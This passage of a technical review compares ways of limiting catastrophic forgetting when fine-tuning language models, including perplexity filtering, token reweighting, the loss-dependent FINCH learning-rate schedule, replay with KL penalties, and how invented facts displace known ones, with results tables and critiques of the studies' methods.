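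Two new kinds of number list could help distinguish between these explanations. One would go up in steps of ten, with some numbers replaced by wrong ones, so that the model was confident but mistaken. The other would draw every number from the same small set, so that the model was unsure at first but the gradients added up instead of cancelling. If only the list with wrong numbers did more harm than random numbers, entropy would be the better explanation. If both lists did, the harm would come from gradients that don't cancel.

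## What does filtering cost, and can forgetting be limited without it?

Unfamiliar names, facts and words have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter removes much of what the model is supposed to learn. In an experiment with invented biographies, STM prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost nothing from the biographies. Taking smaller training steps and replaying older text can limit forgetting without removing any tokens, so training on high-perplexity tokens doesn't have to damage the model's abilities.

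### Learning facts about invented authors

Prashant and colleagues used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The test has 400 rephrased questions, and the model has to choose the right answer over several altered versions. For each method, they tried a range of settings and kept the model that learned the new facts best. In the table, "general" is the average change in points on four benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning), MMLU and IFEval.

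| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 | 76.0% | −12.2 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −1.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |

The original models score above 50% without knowing the authors, probably because some of the altered answers are easy to rule out. A score of about 53% therefore indicates that a model has learned nothing. After training with STM, Qwen answered one more question correctly than before, and Llama answered eight fewer.

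For Qwen, the methods that learned less also forgot less. FLOW, which gives less weight to whole examples with high loss, produced 80% of SFT's gain and most of its forgetting. If all the biographies are about equally surprising, FLOW gives them nearly equal weights and so trains much like SFT, because Adam cancels a factor that all the gradients share. TALR and DFT, which give less weight to individual improbable tokens, produced 30% and 8% of the gain.

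Llama fits this pattern less well. It forgot more with FLOW than with SFT, mainly because its IFEval score fell by 36.9 points with FLOW and 21.7 with SFT. With STM, which trains only on predictable tokens, its IFEval score fell by 12.3 points even though it learned nothing about the authors.

Some of the drop in IFEval performance may come from a change in style. After SFT on the biographies, Qwen's average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, and short answers can miss some of the requirements in a long instruction.

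Prashant and colleagues report that loosening the filter by raising STM's perplexity threshold improved learning but brought forgetting back to about the level of SFT, though they give no figures. In the experiment with Gemma on Python problems, by contrast, masking only the most extreme 6% of tokens prevented nearly all the forgetting. In the biographies, the tokens that teach the facts may also be the ones that cause the forgetting.

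DFT did poorly here, but in mathematics it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more than SFT did. That model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, so it could improve by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do some of the time. A fictional author's birthplace, however, is entirely new to a model. Giving less weight to improbable tokens seems to work when training sharpens existing skills and to fail when the model has to learn something new.

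### The cost of a hard cut-off in mathematics

Masking can also reduce learning when the subject is familiar to the model. Diao and colleagues compared EAFT, which gives low-entropy tokens less weight, with a mask that removes the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Both methods prevented forgetting, but Qwen3-4B's average score in mathematics, the target task, rose from 68.3 to 69.3 with EAFT and fell to 65.6 with the mask.

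Unlike a perplexity filter, this mask removes many tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly. Those tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the loss in performance is more likely to come from the confident conflicts that the mask also removes. Diao and colleagues conclude that these conflicts carry information the model needs, and that reducing their weight is better than discarding them.

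There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the average includes two short AIME competitions, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to only about three problems. Second, the EAFT paper also tests a version of EAFT that is nearly a mask, with a steep curve that gives a token a weight of 0.5 at the mask's cut-off and only 0.006 at zero entropy. This version reportedly preserved both mathematics and general abilities. If the model needed the most confident conflicts, its mathematics score should have fallen here too.

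### Smaller steps while the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues propose a method called FINCH, which keeps every token and changes only the learning rate. Fine-tuning usually starts with a brief warm-up and then lowers the learning rate gradually, so some of the largest steps come early, when the new text is most surprising. FINCH takes small steps at that stage and larger ones later:

learning rate = the smaller of η_base / √(L̄ + ε) and η_max

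L̄ is a running average of the loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the program sets L̄ to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new batch's loss. The maximum rate, η_max, is 5 × 10⁻⁵ in all the experiments, while η_base varies. The square root comes from the forgetting bound discussed earlier, and the schedule keeps the bound's main term constant.

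If η_base is 5 × 10⁻⁶, the learning rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ at an average loss of 4, 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a loss of 1, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.04. It reaches its maximum of 5 × 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.01, which is 20 times the rate at a loss of 4.

Because FINCH uses a running average of the loss, L̄, a single high-loss batch has little effect on the learning rate. If L̄ is 1 and the next batch has a loss of 4, L̄ rises to 1.3 and the learning rate falls by 12%. FINCH therefore resembles a long warm-up whose speed depends on how quickly the model learns. Comparing FINCH with an equally long warm-up that ignores the loss would show whether tracking the loss helps.

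FINCH can succeed where gradient clipping failed because the learning rate multiplies the step after Adam has rescaled it, so a lower rate makes the step smaller.

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH with two models on three tasks: the biographies, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. For Galician, another language model compared the trained model's writing with the original model's, ignoring the content, so 50% means no improvement. Each cell gives the target score in percent, followed by the average change in points on the four general benchmarks.

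| Task and model | Original | SFT | STM | Small learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 (−9.6) | 53.8 (+0.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| Authors, Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 83.3 (−9.0) | 50.8 (−3.4) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 62.5 (−10.9) | 49.2 (+0.4) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 55.8 (−9.6) | 55.0 (−0.8) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
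| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 89.0 (−14.3) | 81.5 (−1.0) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
| Galician, Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 97.0 (−8.5) | 95.0 (−4.0) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

FINCH learned about as much as SFT in every row. Its small leads on chemistry mean little, because the test seems, judging by the scores, to have only 120 questions, so 2.5 points is three questions. Summed over the six rows, general scores changed by −61.9 points with SFT and −3.9 with FINCH, a 93% smaller loss.

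By the same calculation, training with a small learning rate throughout reduced forgetting by 92%, and STM reduced it by 87%. FINCH's main advantage over these methods is that it learns more. SFT may also look worse than it has to, because Prashant and colleagues chose its settings only by target accuracy. Slightly slower training might have learned almost as much with less forgetting.

How much STM reduced learning varied widely between tasks. Models trained with it learned almost nothing about the authors, but on chemistry, Llama answered only about one fewer question correctly than with SFT. The reduction for Galician was in between. Once a sentence has begun in Galician, the later words are probably easier to predict, so a filter leaves the model more to learn from than it does with an invented name.

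### Truthfulness after filtering

STM did some damage that the four general benchmarks did not detect. Prashant and colleagues also tested Qwen on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions.

| Qwen3-4B trained on | SFT | STM | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | −13.9 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Chemistry | −5.9 | −10.0 | +0.2 |
| Galician | −7.8 | −12.0 | −4.0 |

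After fine-tuning on chemistry and Galician, STM reduced truthfulness more than SFT did, even though general benchmark scores had hardly changed. These are single results from one small model. The paper's Galician table also lists the same figures for FLOW as for SFT, which may be a copying error. Still, the truthfulness results give some reason to doubt that good benchmark scores mean a filter has preserved everything else.

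### What FINCH implies about perplexity

The biography results show that training on surprising tokens isn't enough to cause much forgetting. Qwen trained on the same invented names and facts with FINCH as with SFT, and FINCH didn't reduce any token's weight relative to the others in its batch. Qwen learned the facts equally well with both methods, but its general scores didn't fall with FINCH.

However, the results don't show that perplexity is harmless. FINCH takes its smallest steps when the text is most surprising, which should limit forgetting if high perplexity contributes to it. High-perplexity tokens may do damage mainly when training combines them with large steps. Researchers could test this by training on the same dataset with two schedules that have the same average learning rate, one with large steps early and the other with large steps late. If surprise matters, the early large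 steps should cause more forgetting.

### A small learning rate throughout

A low learning rate for the whole run is a simpler remedy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on clinical scores, lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ reduced average accuracy on the clinical task from 55.8% to 53.4%, but raised the average general score after training from 38.1% to 69.2%. For most purposes, the gain in general ability far outweighs the loss on the clinical task.

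Their theoretical analysis connects the learning rate to perplexity. Under its assumptions, the largest step that keeps forgetting within a chosen limit is proportional to

permitted forgetting / √(number of low-probability tokens per example)

An example with four times as many surprising tokens therefore calls for steps half as large. Lin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained a model to classify products from an online shop, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ balanced learning and forgetting better than 5 × 10⁻⁶ when the answers included written reasoning, but the two rates worked about equally well when the answers contained only the label. Label-only answers contain fewer surprising tokens, but they also have no reasoning style for the model to copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity.

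Wu and colleagues also reduced the learning rate for ordinary training on the Python problems from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. This cut the performance loss on non-target tasks from 34.7% to 1.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 38.2% to 4.7% for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama, STM's advantage in forgetting shrank from about 35 percentage points to 3, so the same high-perplexity tokens did very little harm at the lower learning rate.

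These Python experiments are a poor test of how much a low learning rate limits learning, because Llama improved little at any setting. Its target score rose by 1.3% (about three extra problems out of 378) with ordinary training at the lowest rate, and by 3.2% (about seven) with STM at the standard rate. Wu and colleagues also report forgetting for ordinary training only at these two rates, so it might have largely disappeared at a rate well above 10⁻⁷.

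A small learning rate hurt learning much more on the biographies. Qwen reached 65.8% on the new facts and Llama 69.5%, compared with about 83% for SFT. Prashant and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points, and each run made at most five passes through the data.

The slow runs may have needed more training. *Forgetting in Language Models* measured how many steps very small models needed to reach a fixed loss on Spanish text after pretraining on English. At low learning rates, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps. If the same holds for larger models, a run at a tenth of the usual rate needs about ten times as many steps, and stopping it after five passes would exaggerate how much learning is lost at the low rate. The main drawback of the low rate would then be the extra computing time.

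Extra training time might not remove the trade-off completely. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with a small learning rate still showed some forgetting in certain cases, and in others learned noticeably less than models trained with a larger one.

### Restraining the weights or changing the data

Other ways of restraining training have less consistent results. Thede and colleagues trained medium-sized models on legal data and tried to keep them close to the originals using LoRA with different ranks and merging, which combines the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Both methods reduced forgetting, but the models also improved less on legal tasks.

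In the biography experiment, averaging Qwen's fine-tuned weights with the original ones increased forgetting from 9.6 points to 15.7. This is surprising, because moving weights back towards their original values should normally reduce forgetting. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the new facts, which may have favoured runs whose weights had moved much further from the original values before averaging.

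Thede and colleagues also tested whether the subject of the training data caused the forgetting, by replacing the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction and preference data. Mathematics and reasoning then declined slightly more, but the models answered rephrased questions better. Other abilities also showed a mix of gains and losses, so Thede and colleagues conclude that changing the data alone doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

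That conclusion shouldn't be applied directly to perplexity filtering, because the comparison varied the source of the data without controlling its perplexity. Thede and colleagues suggest that finer properties of the data matter, and perplexity could be one of them. The training method clearly matters too. Under matched training conditions, SFT reduced average scores by 12.7%, while training on preferences between answers reduced them by 2.7%.

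### Reminding the model of older text

Replay adds text like the model's earlier training data to the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* writes the combined objective as

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × replay loss

where λ sets the strength of the reminder. The replay loss can be the usual token loss on the older text or a KL penalty on the same text. Neither version removes tokens from the new data.

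The original pretraining data is often unavailable, but a language model can generate a substitute. In their main test on an existing model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To collect replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. The output resembled pretraining data and included a medical abstract, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code.

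Ordinary fine-tuning improved Llama's Verilog coding but lowered its average score on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Adding a KL penalty on the self-generated text prevented almost all of this forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3.

Training on the OLMo text with the ordinary token loss instead caused more forgetting than using no replay. This fits the evidence on off-model data. The token loss trains the model to imitate text that is partly new to it, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to the model's own predictions for that text, however uncertain they are. The penalty has no gradient until fine-tuning changes the model.

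KL penalties had mixed results in earlier experiments, which may be partly because they were computed on different text. A penalty computed on general text directly protects the model's predictions about general subjects, while one computed on the new examples may not.

Replay also allows faster training than a small learning rate does. With replay, the small English models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes. However, processing the replayed text takes some extra computing time.

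A model also needs spare capacity to learn without forgetting. One model with 6 million parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. When it was then fine-tuned on Spanish, its English got worse as its Spanish improved, even with a KL penalty. A model of the same size trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. In a model as saturated as the first, even perfectly chosen training tokens may displace something it has already learned.

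Except in the Llama experiment, all these models were tiny, and most had 46 million parameters or fewer. Some modern small models train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so limited capacity could matter in practice. But the experiments don't show how much forgetting limited capacity causes in those models.

### Which new facts displace old ones?

New facts can do very different amounts of damage, even when the answers look equally unpredictable. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model's accuracy on a separate set of known facts reached 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%.

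The paper counts these new mistakes as hallucinations because the model used to answer the same questions correctly. Accuracy fell more on facts the model had recalled less reliably, from about 64% to 43%.

Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, prevented most of this damage. The model kept 93% of the known facts but learned only 1% of the new ones. STM produced a similar tradeoff with the biographies.

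With a KL penalty, the model learned new facts with much less forgetting. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on familiar facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on both familiar and new facts, penalising differences between its predictions and the copy's. Accuracy on a separate set of known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with SFT. Half of the training examples were familiar facts, so the penalty may have worked partly as replay.

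To find out why new facts displaced old ones, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two more sets, the researchers replaced one or two tokens of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The table compares 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine between the original model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, where 1 means the same direction.

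| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, realistic names caused a drop of 39 points, while random identifiers never caused a drop of more than 4. The model learned all the new facts in every case, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the difference. The number of new facts alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

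The paper explains this with a simplified model of memory, in which one training step changes the score of an answer to an old question by

η × effect on the answer × overlap between the old and new subjects

The middle term is close to zero when the model already predicts the new answer, and can be large when the answer is surprising. The overlap determines which old facts are affected. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. Learning an equally surprising answer for an unrelated identifier can leave the model's prediction for Milan unchanged. A perplexity filter measures only the surprise, not the overlap.

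Changes inside the model support this account. After training on realistic names, its representations of real places had drifted by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new representations. The drift was only about 5% after training on random identifiers, or on realistic names with the KL penalty.

Entropy could still explain part of the difference. The original model may confidently predict that Bergadena is in Italy, since the name resembles Bergamo, but make no confident prediction for a random identifier. The answer "Greece" would then contradict a confident prediction only in the first case. Comparing only places where the original model had the same entropy and gave the right country the same probability would show whether overlap matters by itself.
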